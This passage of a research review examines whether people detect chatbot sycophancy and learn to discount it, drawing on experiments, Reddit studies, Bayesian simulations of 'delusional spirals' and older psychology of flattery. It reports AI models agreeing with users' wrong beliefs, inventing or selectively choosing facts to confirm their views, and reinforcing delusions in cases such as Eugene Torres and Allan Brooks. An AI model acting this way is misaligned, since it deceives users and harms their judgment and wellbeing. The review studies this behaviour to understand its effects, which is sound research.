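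Flattery was easier to notice in this study than in the middle of a chat, because participants read a series of prepared replies and answered a questionnaire whose wording implied that the assistant might be flattering them. The results show that people can recognise flattery when prompted to look for it. One of the six questionnaire statements is about whether the reply matched the user's point of view, which is equally true of warranted agreement, so a high score does not show that the agreement was unwarranted.

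### Whether the user can check

*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) found that people trusted an agreeable version of ChatGPT much less than the standard one on questions with definite answers. One hundred people answered three such questions, including the month in which Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a custom version instructed to agree with whatever answer they proposed. Everyone had to consult their assistant on the first question but could ignore it on the other two. With standard ChatGPT, 47 of 50 people used the assistant and followed it throughout, compared with 29 of 50 with the agreeable version.

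Carro also showed half of each group the correct answer after each question. Among users of the agreeable version, self-reported trust fell significantly only for those who saw the answers, which suggests that checking matters. But these groups had only about 25 people each, and they behaved similarly. Thirteen users who saw the answers followed the assistant throughout, as did 16 who didn't see them. Even without seeing the answers, 15 of those 16 said its replies were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 said this was because it agreed with them.

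When an assistant repeats a user's own answer, following it looks the same as ignoring it and keeping that answer. This may explain why participants seemed to follow an assistant they distrusted. Some of the 29 people whom the study counted as trusting the assistant may not have trusted it.

The agreement was also hard to miss. Carro describes it as highly exaggerated, and some participants attributed it to the prompt they had been told to enter, which drew the model's attention to their beliefs. The study excluded 41% of its original participants, some of them because the custom version had malfunctioned and put accuracy first. These results are good evidence that people can lose trust in blatant agreement on factual questions, but they provide little evidence about subtler cases.

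Users can miss a chatbot's excessive agreement even when they see the results of its advice. The students in the study by Bo and colleagues could measure how well their programs performed, but a poor score could have come from the chatbot, the student's question or the difficulty of the task. One student remarked that wrong information is easy to spot if you know the field well, but people often ask for advice because they lack that knowledge.

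Replies about personal matters can't be checked against a correct answer, and people may also want something different from them. In Yu and Rau's results, trust fell most visibly in work scenarios and disputes about tasks, and less in some personal conflicts. In relationship conflicts, the most extreme flattery even seemed warmer than the next level down. Someone who has just quarrelled with their sister may take lavish praise as emotional support, but a bakery owner would take the same praise of a spreadsheet as a sign that the assistant hadn't checked it.

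These differences could explain why trust rose in Cheng and colleagues' study of ordinary endorsement in personal quarrels but fell in Carro's study of exaggerated endorsement on factual questions. But because the experiments differ in all these ways at once, comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. The evidence about tone is stronger because Sun and Wang varied it within one experiment.

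### How users say they detect it

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied users outside the laboratory. They searched Reddit's ChatGPT forum for 73 terms related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025.

Many users look for stock phrases, such as "Perfect" or "Excellent" at the start or an offer to do more at the end. These are easy to spot but are weak evidence of whether the answer is right. Some people skip the compliments, which saves time but doesn't correct for numerical sycophancy.

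Other users test the assistant by changing what they tell it. A startup founder gave ChatGPT deliberately flawed business ideas, and it supported them all. Another user posed as an irrational, hostile person, and ChatGPT accepted what this character told it. The founder's test is a good one because it estimates how often the assistant agrees with someone who is wrong, which is half of the likelihood ratio. The other half is how often it agrees with someone who is right. Estimating that requires sound ideas too, since an assistant that criticised everything would also pass the founder's test.

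Users can also pretend that their own work is someone else's. Benchmark results from Naveed and Fain suggest that this helps, but that hiding the user's opinion of the work helps more. They asked for feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a short remark from the user, and had another model judge which feedback was more positive.

| User's remark about the work | No special instructions | Told to put accuracy first |
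|---|---|---|
| Really likes it | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| Wrote it | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| Did not write it | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| Really dislikes it | 2.2% | 7.1% |

*Share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which feedback was more positive with the remark than without it. A remark with no effect would score about 50%.*

Someone who presents a poem as a friend's work but adds that they love it has probably hidden the less important fact.

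Reddit users also compare ChatGPT with other assistants, search engines and books. Some found that Claude or Gemini criticised ideas that ChatGPT had praised. A second assistant's criticism is useful, but its approval adds less, because the two may share a bias. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on Reddit posts about quarrels in which voters had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the narrator's side 51% of the time.

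Comparing versions from memory is less dependable. One user recalled that GPT-4o was objective in its April release and became too agreeable after May, but OpenAI dates its most notorious sycophantic update to late April.

Reversing or rewording a question is a simple form of the two-sided test that Buchan ran on Llama. One Reddit user warned that if you ask whether bananas are an allergen and mention that you felt ill after eating one, ChatGPT will lean towards that explanation. Asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas gives a more balanced reply. Others noticed ChatGPT contradicting itself on subjects such as dental care and cars, and concluded that it was trying to agree with them. But a model can give different answers to the same question. When Yu and Rau used models to rate replies, they repeated each rating 100 times to allow for this. To tell whether the wording caused the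 difference, a user would need to try each version more than once, in a new chat each time.

Discovering sycophancy can also lead people to overcorrect. ChatGPT had convinced one user that their project would succeed. After learning how readily it flatters, the user lost all motivation, even though uninformative praise is not evidence that a project is bad.

People who post about sycophancy are more interested in ChatGPT than typical users, since they joined a forum about it, and the search terms used to find their posts favoured people who had already noticed the problem. The posts therefore show how some users detect sycophancy, but not how many do. Not everyone who noticed it objected. By a rough count of emotional words, about 10% of the discussions were positive about sycophancy or similar behaviour and 9.5% were negative. Some people valued the validation during trauma or loneliness.

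Noshin and colleagues had only users' accounts, so they could not establish how often users were right to suspect flattery. Someone convinced that ChatGPT always flatters may mistake deserved agreement for flattery.

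## Can users learn the right discount from experience?

Users can learn how much an assistant's agreement is worth only if they find out which of their own ideas were right, and often they never do. Someone who has seen hundreds of an assistant's replies over a year may still not have learned this. If a bakery owner closes on Mondays because the assistant agreed with the idea, nobody will know what the bakery would have earned on those days.

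An owner who does learn the outcomes can still be misled by counting how often the assistant is right. Suppose the owner is right about 70% of the yes-or-no questions in the business. An assistant that always agrees will also be right 70% of the time, simply by repeating the owner's answers. To estimate the likelihood ratio, the owner has to look separately at the questions they got wrong and count how many of those mistakes the assistant endorsed. An honest assistant whose judgments are right 90% of the time would endorse about 10% of them, while the same assistant with a sycophancy rate of 0.5 would endorse 55%. To collect ten mistakes, the owner would have to find out the answers to about 33 questions.

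### Using agreement in place of answers

Users who never learn the answers can still see how often the assistant agrees with what they already think, and this can indicate how accurate it is. More accurate advisers agree with a user more often, as long as the user does better than chance and the advisers make up their own minds. For example, if a user is right 70% of the time and an independent adviser is right 80% of the time, they agree on 62% of questions (56% where both are right and 6% where both are wrong). An adviser who was right only 60% of the time would agree on 54%.

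Sycophancy breaks this link. An honest assistant that is right 90% of the time would agree with this owner on 66% of questions. If it agreed automatically half the time, it would agree on 83% of questions, but its accuracy would fall to 80%. An owner who judged the two versions by agreement would prefer the less accurate one.

In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) tested whether people judge advisers this way. Participants glimpsed two boxes of dots and said which contained more. One of four computer-generated advisers then gave an opinion, and participants could revise their answer. Half heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

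In the first experiment, 46 people received advice from advisers who judged independently of them. People rated the more accurate advisers higher and followed them more, and feedback made no reliable difference. Users can therefore learn something about an independent adviser's accuracy without seeing the correct answers.

In the second experiment, with another 46 people, the researchers removed that independence by varying how often each adviser was right and, separately, how often it agreed with the participant's first answer.

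| Adviser | Agrees when the participant is right | Agrees when the participant is wrong | Likelihood ratio of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often agrees | 93% | 50% | 1.9 |
| Accurate, agrees less | 79% | 17% | 4.7 |
| Inaccurate, often agrees | 79% | 83% | 0.9 |
| Inaccurate, agrees less | 64% | 50% | 1.3 |

*Expected rates for a participant whose first answers are right 70% of the time. The accurate advisers are right 80% of the time and the inaccurate ones 60%.*

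The inaccurate adviser that often agreed most resembles a sycophant, since its agreement carried almost no information. Without feedback, people rated the two agreeable advisers as more competent, and accuracy had no detectable effect on their ratings. With feedback, accuracy had the largest effect, but people still rated agreeable advisers somewhat higher.

Accurate advisers did have slightly more influence on people who had no feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people who feel sure of their answer give an adviser more credit for agreeing. Since people tend to be surer when they are right, this slightly favours accurate advisers. The same habit could backfire with a sycophantic assistant. UK AISI found that assistants are more sycophantic towards users who sound certain, so they would agree most readily when agreement earns them the most trust.

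People also use agreement to decide whom to ask. In nine experiments reported in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024), with 360 people in the final analysis, participants got to know two advisers and then chose between them. Without feedback, people tended to prefer advisers who agreed with them more often. When one adviser was more accurate and the other agreed with them more often, people with feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one, while the choices of those without it varied widely. Feedback seems to be enough to make most people prefer accuracy, at least on questions about historical dates, where the right answer is available immediately.

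### Does this happen with AI?

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, ran a similar test with a prediction model. They asked 301 people to predict whether participants in speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw the model's, and then gave a final answer. For the first 20 cases, they used ones where most people in a pilot study had confidently given the same answer. That answer was right in 14 cases and wrong in 6.

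Each participant saw one of three models, all of which were right on 14 of the 20 cases. One model agreed with the majority every time, including on its six mistakes, so its agreement was no evidence that the majority was right. Another agreed on only eight cases, and the majority was right on all eight. The third was in between.

The three models made identical predictions on ten further cases, but people relied more on the model that had always agreed with them than on the one that had agreed least. They did so whether the predictions were right or wrong. They also considered the always-agreeing model more accurate, competent and reliable.

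In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed each model's accuracy on the first 20 cases before people went on to the rest. Reliance then depended on the stated accuracy and no longer on earlier agreement. But an accuracy score can hide important differences between models. All three models in the first experiment would have scored 70%, even though one caught all six of the majority's mistakes and another caught none.

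Not every experiment finds that agreement increases reliance. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) asked 493 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. By switching between two real models, they made the algorithm match each participant on one, five or nine of ten difficult cases. The level of agreement had little effect on how much people later relied on the algorithm. But people who received no feedback became more confident in their own predictions when the algorithm agreed with them more often.

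Lu and Yin used cases that people found easy, while Fogliato and colleagues used difficult ones, so the two results are compatible if people give credit mainly for agreement with views they feel sure about. The studies also differ in other ways. For example, Fogliato and colleagues showed people the algorithm's probabilities and told them that these were well calibrated. Their result suggests that measuring only reliance can miss part of the harm. The bakery owner might rely no more on an agreeable assistant than before, yet become more confident about closing on Mondays.

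People also give too much weight to agreement between sources that are not independent. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. Some saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the other two agreed with each other.

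Agreement between the verdicts therefore did not indicate whether the advice was right, but seeing it made people more compliant. They followed correct advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) and rejected wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). Seeing the verdicts disagree had almost no effect. Participants never learned the true answers, so they could not discover that agreement was uninformative. The study suggests what may happen when someone asks an assistant to check its own earlier approval, since both verdicts came from the same model, although it did not study agreement with the user.

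### What a perfect learner could do

These participants may have simply been bad at weighing evidence. Chandra and colleagues asked how a perfect reasoner would do in a conversation where only the chatbot supplies evidence. Their simulated user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are, and starts out undecided. The conversation proceeds in rounds, each with four steps:

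1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous will say so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, such as the result of a new study and a report of how a child reacted to a flu jab. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. The chatbot makes one claim. With a probability equal to its sycophancy rate, it picks whatever claim best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and will make one up if necessary. Otherwise, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
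4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The chatbot doesn't know whether vaccines are safe and isn't trying to persuade the user either way.

A naive user takes every claim as an honest report, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user ever becomes 99% sure of the falsehood. The naive user reaches that threshold after hearing 12 more misleading claims than accurate ones.

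The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 sycophancy rates, from 0 to 1. Spirals were very rare with an honest chatbot, significantly more common at a rate of 0.1, and occurred in half of conversations at a rate of 1. A chatbot that always flatters gives the user no information about vaccines, so the user ends up convinced of whichever opinion they stated first.

Spirals happen because the user's opinion affects the evidence they get. At a sycophancy rate of 0.5, a user who is nearly convinced that vaccines are safe hears support for that view in 80% of rounds, while a user who is nearly convinced that vaccines are dangerous hears support for that view in 70% of rounds and so has little chance of recovering. A simulated chatbot that made claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals at every rate, so the falsehoods alone do not explain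 the effect.

### The informed user

Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may flatter and exactly how it does so, but not how often. This informed user starts by considering every sycophancy rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After each claim, they update their beliefs about both vaccines and the chatbot. If the claims keep matching the user's stated opinions, the user raises their estimate of the sycophancy rate and gives later matches less weight. The user thus learns a discount from experience, without being told the truth about vaccines.

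This works on average. Users who talk to a very sycophantic chatbot recognise that it is unreliable and remain undecided, while those who talk to a less sycophantic one gradually learn that vaccines are safe. Spirals are much rarer among these users than among naive users at every rate of sycophancy.

But they are still significantly more common than with an honest chatbot at sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5. They decline from 0.6 upwards because the chatbot agrees so reliably that the user soon notices. Moderate sycophancy is therefore the most dangerous for an informed user. A moderately sycophantic chatbot reports enough honest facts to deserve some trust, so the user can mistake a run of flattery for real evidence. Chandra and colleagues cite measured rates of 50% to 70% for a range of leading models in 2025, which fall on both sides of the point where the risk begins to decline.

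A perfect reasoner can be misled by a strategy they fully understand. If every sycophancy rate really were equally common among chatbots, informed users who became 99% sure would be wrong no more than about 1% of the time, so their discount would be calibrated across all those chatbots together. But each user talks to only one chatbot, and the risk of a confident mistake is higher if that chatbot's rate is hard to detect. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a well-known result in economics, in which a prosecutor can win more convictions by choosing what evidence to gather, even if the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

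### Flattery that uses only true facts

A sycophantic chatbot is even harder to detect if it never makes anything up. In another version of the simulation, sycophantic replies had to be true, so the chatbot chose whichever of its two facts better supported the user's view. Each fact had only a 40% chance of supporting the false view, but the chance that at least one did was 64%.

This chatbot misled naive users less than the one that invented claims, but it misled informed users more. Among informed users, spirals became more common as the sycophancy rate rose, without falling off at high rates, and they were significantly more common than with an honest chatbot at sycophancy rates of 0.2 and above.

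Chandra and colleagues suspect that flattery is harder to detect when a chatbot selects facts than when it invents them, and the match rates support this. If a user is still undecided, an honest chatbot's claims would match the user's stated opinions 50% of the time. A chatbot that always flattered would match them 100% of the time by inventing facts, but 74% of the time by selecting them. The user would therefore need many more rounds to tell the fact-selecting chatbot from an honest one.

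The researchers treat the perfect reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist. That limit holds for someone who relies only on the chatbot, but real users can also ask a doctor or read a newspaper, and the simulation leaves out such sources. Real users also rarely start undecided about outlandish claims. The researchers report that a stronger initial belief in the truth makes spirals rarer but does not change which chatbots are most dangerous.

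### Suspecting flattery and continuing

Users can suspect a chatbot of flattery and still be misled by it, as the cases of Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks show. Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Brooks became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. According to Chandra and colleagues, transcripts show that both men came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral into delusion.

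This looks like the informed user's failure, but the simulation does not prove that it is. The transcripts show that Torres and Brooks had doubts, but not how much they discounted the chatbot's replies because of them. Their suspicion may also have come too late. The informed user starts discounting in the first round, whereas someone who becomes suspicious after weeks would have to reconsider everything the chatbot had already led them to believe. The two cases also cannot show how often suspicion fails, because anyone who suspected flattery and closed the chat would not have made the news.

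### Learning from examples that the assistant chose

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths tested whether people learn from a chatbot that selects the evidence it shows them. They gave 557 people a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be correct. GPT-5.1 then gave them three more numbers before the next round.

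The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people in such puzzles guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". A chatbot reply of 8, 10, 12 fits both the guess and the real rule, so it gives no reason to prefer the guess. A reply of 2, 8, 14 would show that the guess was wrong.

The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of the chatbot. One picked examples that fitted the person's guess, one picked examples that contradicted it, and one used random sets of even numbers. They told a fourth to praise people's thinking enthusiastically but gave it no instructions about examples. The last was ordinary GPT-5.1, which they asked only to run the game.

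| Version of the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

*Confidence is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the change is from the first round to the third.*

Ordinary GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as the version that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often, and they became far less confident because the examples kept proving their guesses wrong. Of the people who used the version told to praise them, 11.8% found the rule, which was not noticeably worse than with the ordinary version. In this task, the examples seem to have mattered more than the flattery, so a user who had learned to ignore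 compliments would have been no better protected.

Confidence rose by only 5.4 points, but with the right discount it would not have risen at all, because the chatbot would have offered its examples whether the guess was right or wrong. Most people did not become wildly overconfident with ordinary GPT-5.1, but very few learned anything. Nothing in the conversation suggested that they should doubt the chatbot, since its examples were valid and seemed to support their guesses.

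The puzzle was abstract, the stakes were low, and three rounds gave people little time to become suspicious. GPT-5.1 may also have treated a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it, which would be reasonable and not necessarily sycophantic. The effect on the user would be the same either way. People could have protected themselves by asking for a set of numbers that broke their rule, but since Wason's original study, psychologists have found that people mostly test examples that fit what they already think.

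### Three weeks of flattery

Longer use might make people more sceptical as the praise becomes repetitive. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, followed 1,364 people in the United States for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. A fourth group used no assistant. The researchers chose topics where the person was considering, or had already done, something that might be unwise. Ordinary GPT-4o was not neutral enough, so they added a second step to remove validating language from the neutral version's replies.

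People with the sycophantic assistant felt better understood from the start than people with the neutral one, and this feeling grew faster. They also found the conversations more helpful and intended more strongly to follow the advice, though these ratings stayed flat or declined slightly over the three weeks. Compared with the neutral assistant, the sycophantic one narrowed the gap between people's inclination to seek advice from AI and from friends and family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, a difference that appeared early and lasted throughout.

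These ratings don't directly measure trust in the assistant's accuracy, but they give no sign that people learned to discount it much. At the end, participants rated the sycophantic version as more validating and less challenging, so they had noticed how it behaved. Twelve conversations with the sycophantic version made people like it more, but did not make them more certain of their views than people who used the neutral assistant.

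Sycophancy may also make people less likely to seek the feedback they need. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic assistant were more likely to feel they had talked it through enough. They also expected that it would take more effort to make a friend or relative understand. A friend who knows both sides of a quarrel is one of the few people who could tell the user that the assistant was wrong. The effects were small, however, and people in the three-week study did not spend less time with others.

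Some users may see no reason to switch to a more honest assistant. When Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles of assistant, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, while those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. People may therefore know that an assistant is flattering them and return to it for comfort, which is harmless unless they also act on its advice.

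People do not always prefer agreement, though. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people three AI advisers' replies to everyday dilemmas. Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that appealed to their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour, choosing it 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. The result suggests that people will accept disagreement, and so have a chance to learn from it, if it starts from what they care about.

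### When the assistant changes

All of this assumes that the assistant stays the same while the user learns. Chandra and colleagues' informed user never has to consider that the sycophancy rate might change during the conversation. Real assistants change often, usually without the user doing anything. For example, a user who worked out a discount for GPT-4o in the last days of April 2025 was learning from a version that OpenAI withdrew within a week.

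A discount learned on one model may also be wrong for another. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study of seven model families, in which models agreed with a user's stated wrong belief between 46.6% and 95.1% of the time, depending on the family. If the models' honest judgments were right 90% of the time, agreement would have a likelihood ratio of about 2 for the least sycophantic family and about 1.05 for the most sycophantic. Agreement from the least sycophantic family should raise the bakery owner's confidence from 60% to 75%, while agreement from the most sycophantic should raise it only to 61%. Shapira and colleagues also found a large difference between two models from the same company, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

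Suppose the owner has correctly learned to discount an assistant with a sycophancy rate of 0.5, and an update then lowers the rate to 0.2. After the new version agrees, the owner's confidence should rise from 60% to 83%, but with the old discount it rises only to 72%. If the update had raised the rate, the owner would be too confident instead. Long experience could make matters worse, because someone with a year of evidence about the old version has good reason to treat a few surprising replies as chance.

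The assistant might also agree more often as it accumulates information about the user. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues cleared the chat history after every conversation, whereas many commercial assistants retain information from previous ones. The researchers cite evidence that this kind of personalisation may amplify sycophancy. If so, the discount people learn in their first weeks with an assistant will be too small later.

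Such changes are hard to notice in ordinary use. If the owner is right about 60% of the time, lowering the sycophancy rate from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces agreement from about eight in ten questions to about seven. The owner would learn more by repeating the startup founder's test with ten claims they know to be wrong. The old version would have endorsed five or six, and the new one should endorse about three.

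## How do people discount human flatterers and biased advisers?

Psychologists studied how people respond to flatterers and biased advisers long before chatbots existed. People can think less of the adviser or give the advice less weight, and they often do one without the other. If a salesman tells a bakery owner that she needs a bigger oven, thinking less of him won't keep her from buying the wrong oven unless she also gives his recommendation less weight.

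### A discount that wears off

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students four short articles on current questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Each article ended with the name of its supposed source. For the submarine article, some students saw the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy in an earlier survey, and others saw Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, which 1% had rated trustworthy. The main results come from 61 students who gave their opinions before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. Each read two articles attributed to trusted sources and two attributed to distrusted ones, for a total of 244 readings.

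| | Trusted sources | Distrusted sources |
|---|---|---|
| Net opinion change straight after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Net opinion change after four weeks | about 12% | about 14% |
| Factual questions answered correctly straight after reading | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Factual questions answered correctly after four weeks | 64.5% | 66.7% |

*Net opinion change is the share of readings in which the student moved towards the article's conclusion, minus the share in which the student moved away from it.*

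In Hovland and Weiss's study, distrust of the source reduced an article's immediate effect on students' opinions by about 70%, but students learned about as many facts either way. Hovland and Weiss concluded that students learned the content but resisted accepting it when they distrusted the source. Four weeks later, trusted and distrusted sources had about the same influence, although the students' ratings of the sources had not changed significantly. For example, students apparently still distrusted Pravda but no longer applied that distrust to what they believed about submarines.

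Hovland and two other colleagues had already seen a delayed rise in persuasion among soldiers who watched an Army film, and had named it the sleeper effect. They suspected that people forget who told them something sooner than they forget what they heard. Students whom a distrusted source could still persuade, because they did not already share its view, were more likely to forget who the source was. The proportion of them who could name it fell from 93% to 55% in four weeks, compared with a fall to 77% among students who had already shared its view.

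The evidence for a true sleeper effect is weaker than the table suggests. The rise for distrusted sources was a net nine readings out of 122, and Hovland and Weiss tested only whether the change over time differed between the two kinds of source. Later experimenters also saw the gap between trusted and distrusted sources narrow, but this can happen just because people forget what a trusted source told them.

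Kumkale and Albarracín pooled the available research in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* and found that people became more persuaded over time when both the arguments and the reason for doubting them had made a strong first impression. The increase was larger among people who were more able or motivated to think about the message, and among those who learned the reason for doubt after the message. An owner who studies a convincing brochure and only then learns that the oven manufacturer wrote it would be especially likely to find it more persuasive as time passes.

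Agreement also helped make up for a poor reputation. When a source was trusted, students who already agreed with it said the facts justified its conclusion 72% of the time, compared with 50% for those who did not. When a source was distrusted, the figures were 51% and 37%. Students therefore judged a distrusted source that shared their view about as favorably as a trusted one that did not, which suggests that a distrusted source may recover much of its credibility by telling people what they already think.

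Hovland and Weiss could not tell whether the students' initial discount was the right size, because they had no neutral source for comparison. A source's reputation alone also does not determine how much people will discount it. In two experiments reported in *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978) found that a highly credible source could be more persuasive than a less credible one, less persuasive, or no different, depending partly on the listener's initial opinion.

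### Bias and ignorance need different corrections

People may distrust a source because it knows too little or because it favours one side. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) separated these faults in five experiments about the prices of imaginary used cars. Participants saw a car's blue book value (a standard guide price), estimates from people who had examined the car, or both. The researchers varied how much these people knew about cars and whether they were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral. Participants judged the most the buyer should pay, the least the seller should accept, and the car's true value.

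Estimates from experts had more effect. In the model that Birnbaum and Stegner favoured, people adjust an estimate up or down to allow for bias, then weight it by the source's expertise. Suppose the guide price is $4,000 and a friend of the seller says the car is worth $5,000. A buyer might take off $500 for the friendship and average the remaining $4,500 with the guide price. If the friend is a mechanic whose estimate gets twice the weight of the guide price, the result is about $4,330. If the friend knows little about cars and gets half the weight, it is about $4,170.

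Without the $500 allowance, the buyer's figure would be about $330 higher for the mechanic but only $170 higher for the novice. Correcting for bias therefore matters more when the source is an expert, even though people may feel less need to question experts. Because the cars had no real price, these experiments show how people correct for bias but not whether they correct enough.

If a car seller's friend says the car is worth less than the guide price, the friendship is no reason to doubt him. In a 1966 study, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested how people treat statements against a speaker's own interest, attributing arguments to either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. People took account of whether a statement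 served his interests, as anyone should when a yes-man objects.

A yes-man's interest is harder to spot than the criminal's because it changes with the listener. Listeners can recognise that he has spoken against his interest only if they remember which opinion they gave him.

### Why people believe praise aimed at them

People have a reason not to discount the compliments they receive, because compliments are pleasant to believe. The psychologist Roos Vonk writes in the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* that observers quickly notice when someone is currying favour, whereas the target is less suspicious. Knowing that an employee depends on the boss helps observers notice. They may do so without deliberate thought. In *Impressions of impression management*, Ham and Vonk (2011) report that people spontaneously infer ulterior motives when they read, for example, that John volunteered to help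 paint his boss's house.

*Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reports that Vonk's 2002 experiments show people judge flatterers favourably because they want to believe the good things they hear about themselves. It adds that praise fits the high opinion most people already have of themselves, so they often fail to examine the flatterer's motives. This is another example of expectation-based updating. A boss who thinks their speech went brilliantly will take an employee's praise as a sign of the employee's good judgment.

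Rogers and colleagues then studied how observers judge leaders who grant favours to flatterers. In thirteen studies with 4,612 people, observers often concluded that these leaders had naively fallen for the flattery, and thought them less competent. They assumed that a leader who saw through the flattery would have refused the favour. But a leader may recognise flattery and still reward it, so the favour alone does not show that the leader was fooled.

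*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) combined earlier studies and found that ingratiation slightly improved people's ratings of the ingratiator's performance and had a significantly larger effect on how much they liked the ingratiator. The forum post *Political Skills which Increase Income* reports from Gordon's 69 studies that flattery raised people's evaluations by 0.31 standard deviations and agreeing with their opinions raised them by 0.23. With an effect of 0.31, a flattered person would give a higher rating than an unflattered one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if flattery had no effect.

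Flattery worked less well when its targets saw through it, but according to the post it still had some effect. The post reports that Gordon's average effect was negative outside the laboratory. A comment on the post points out that the difference from laboratory results disappears once the analysis allows for how obvious the ingratiation was. Colleagues who know each other may find ingratiation easier to spot. But flattery does not always fail at work, since a later review of 23 studies, also described in the post, found a positive correlation of 0.23 between ingratiation and career success.

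Observers are sometimes no more sceptical of flattery than its targets. Cavazza and Guidetti, in *Captatio Benevolentiae*, had 63 Italian students read a speech by an imaginary candidate for student office. In one version he said he had always valued the students of their department, in another he praised philosophy students, and in a third he praised nobody. Students rated him higher when he praised their own department than when he praised nobody. His rating when he praised philosophy students fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. Neither kind of praise made the students more suspicious.

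All the participants had been students, so the researchers ran a larger experiment in which the candidate addressed either students or farmers. Praise again improved his ratings among both the people he praised and observers. Observers may therefore be more suspicious than the person being flattered only when they see someone flatter a person who has something to give.

The philosophers Eylon and Heyd (2008) argue in *Flattery* that a flatterer's praise does not convey knowledge even when it is correct, because he would have said something false if that had been more useful. Such a flatterer has an s of 1 in the formula for the sycophantic assistant, so his praise deserves a full discount.

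Eylon and Heyd also describe how powerful people become wary of praise, sometimes so wary that they cannot accept any compliment. They contrast this with the ability to tell honest praise from flattery, which they consider a virtue. A skilled flatterer who never exaggerates may be impossible to detect, and then only the over-suspicious are safe. But even they can be flattered about their suspicion. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, a conspirator boasts that he flatters Caesar by calling him a man who hates flatterers.

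### Discounting a compliment but warming to the flatterer

People can reject a compliment and still like whoever gave it. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta showed this in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010) with a leaflet from an imaginary department store that praised readers' taste in fashion. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants overwhelmingly recognised the leaflet as flattery intended to sell clothes.

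In one experiment, Chan and Sengupta gave some participants only five seconds to answer each question about the store and let others take as long as they liked, according to a summary by HKUST, the Hong Kong university where both worked. Those who had to hurry rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably. Chan and Sengupta concluded that the leaflet produced an automatic liking, which people corrected when they had time to think. Even then, the liking remained alongside their more critical opinion.

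In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store that had not flattered them. Of those who chose immediately, 54% picked the flattering store, close to the even split expected if flattery had no effect and the stores were otherwise equally appealing. Of those who chose three days later, 80% picked it. As with Pravda's article, people seemed to discount the message enough at first but not later, although here they may have retained a good feeling rather than an argument.

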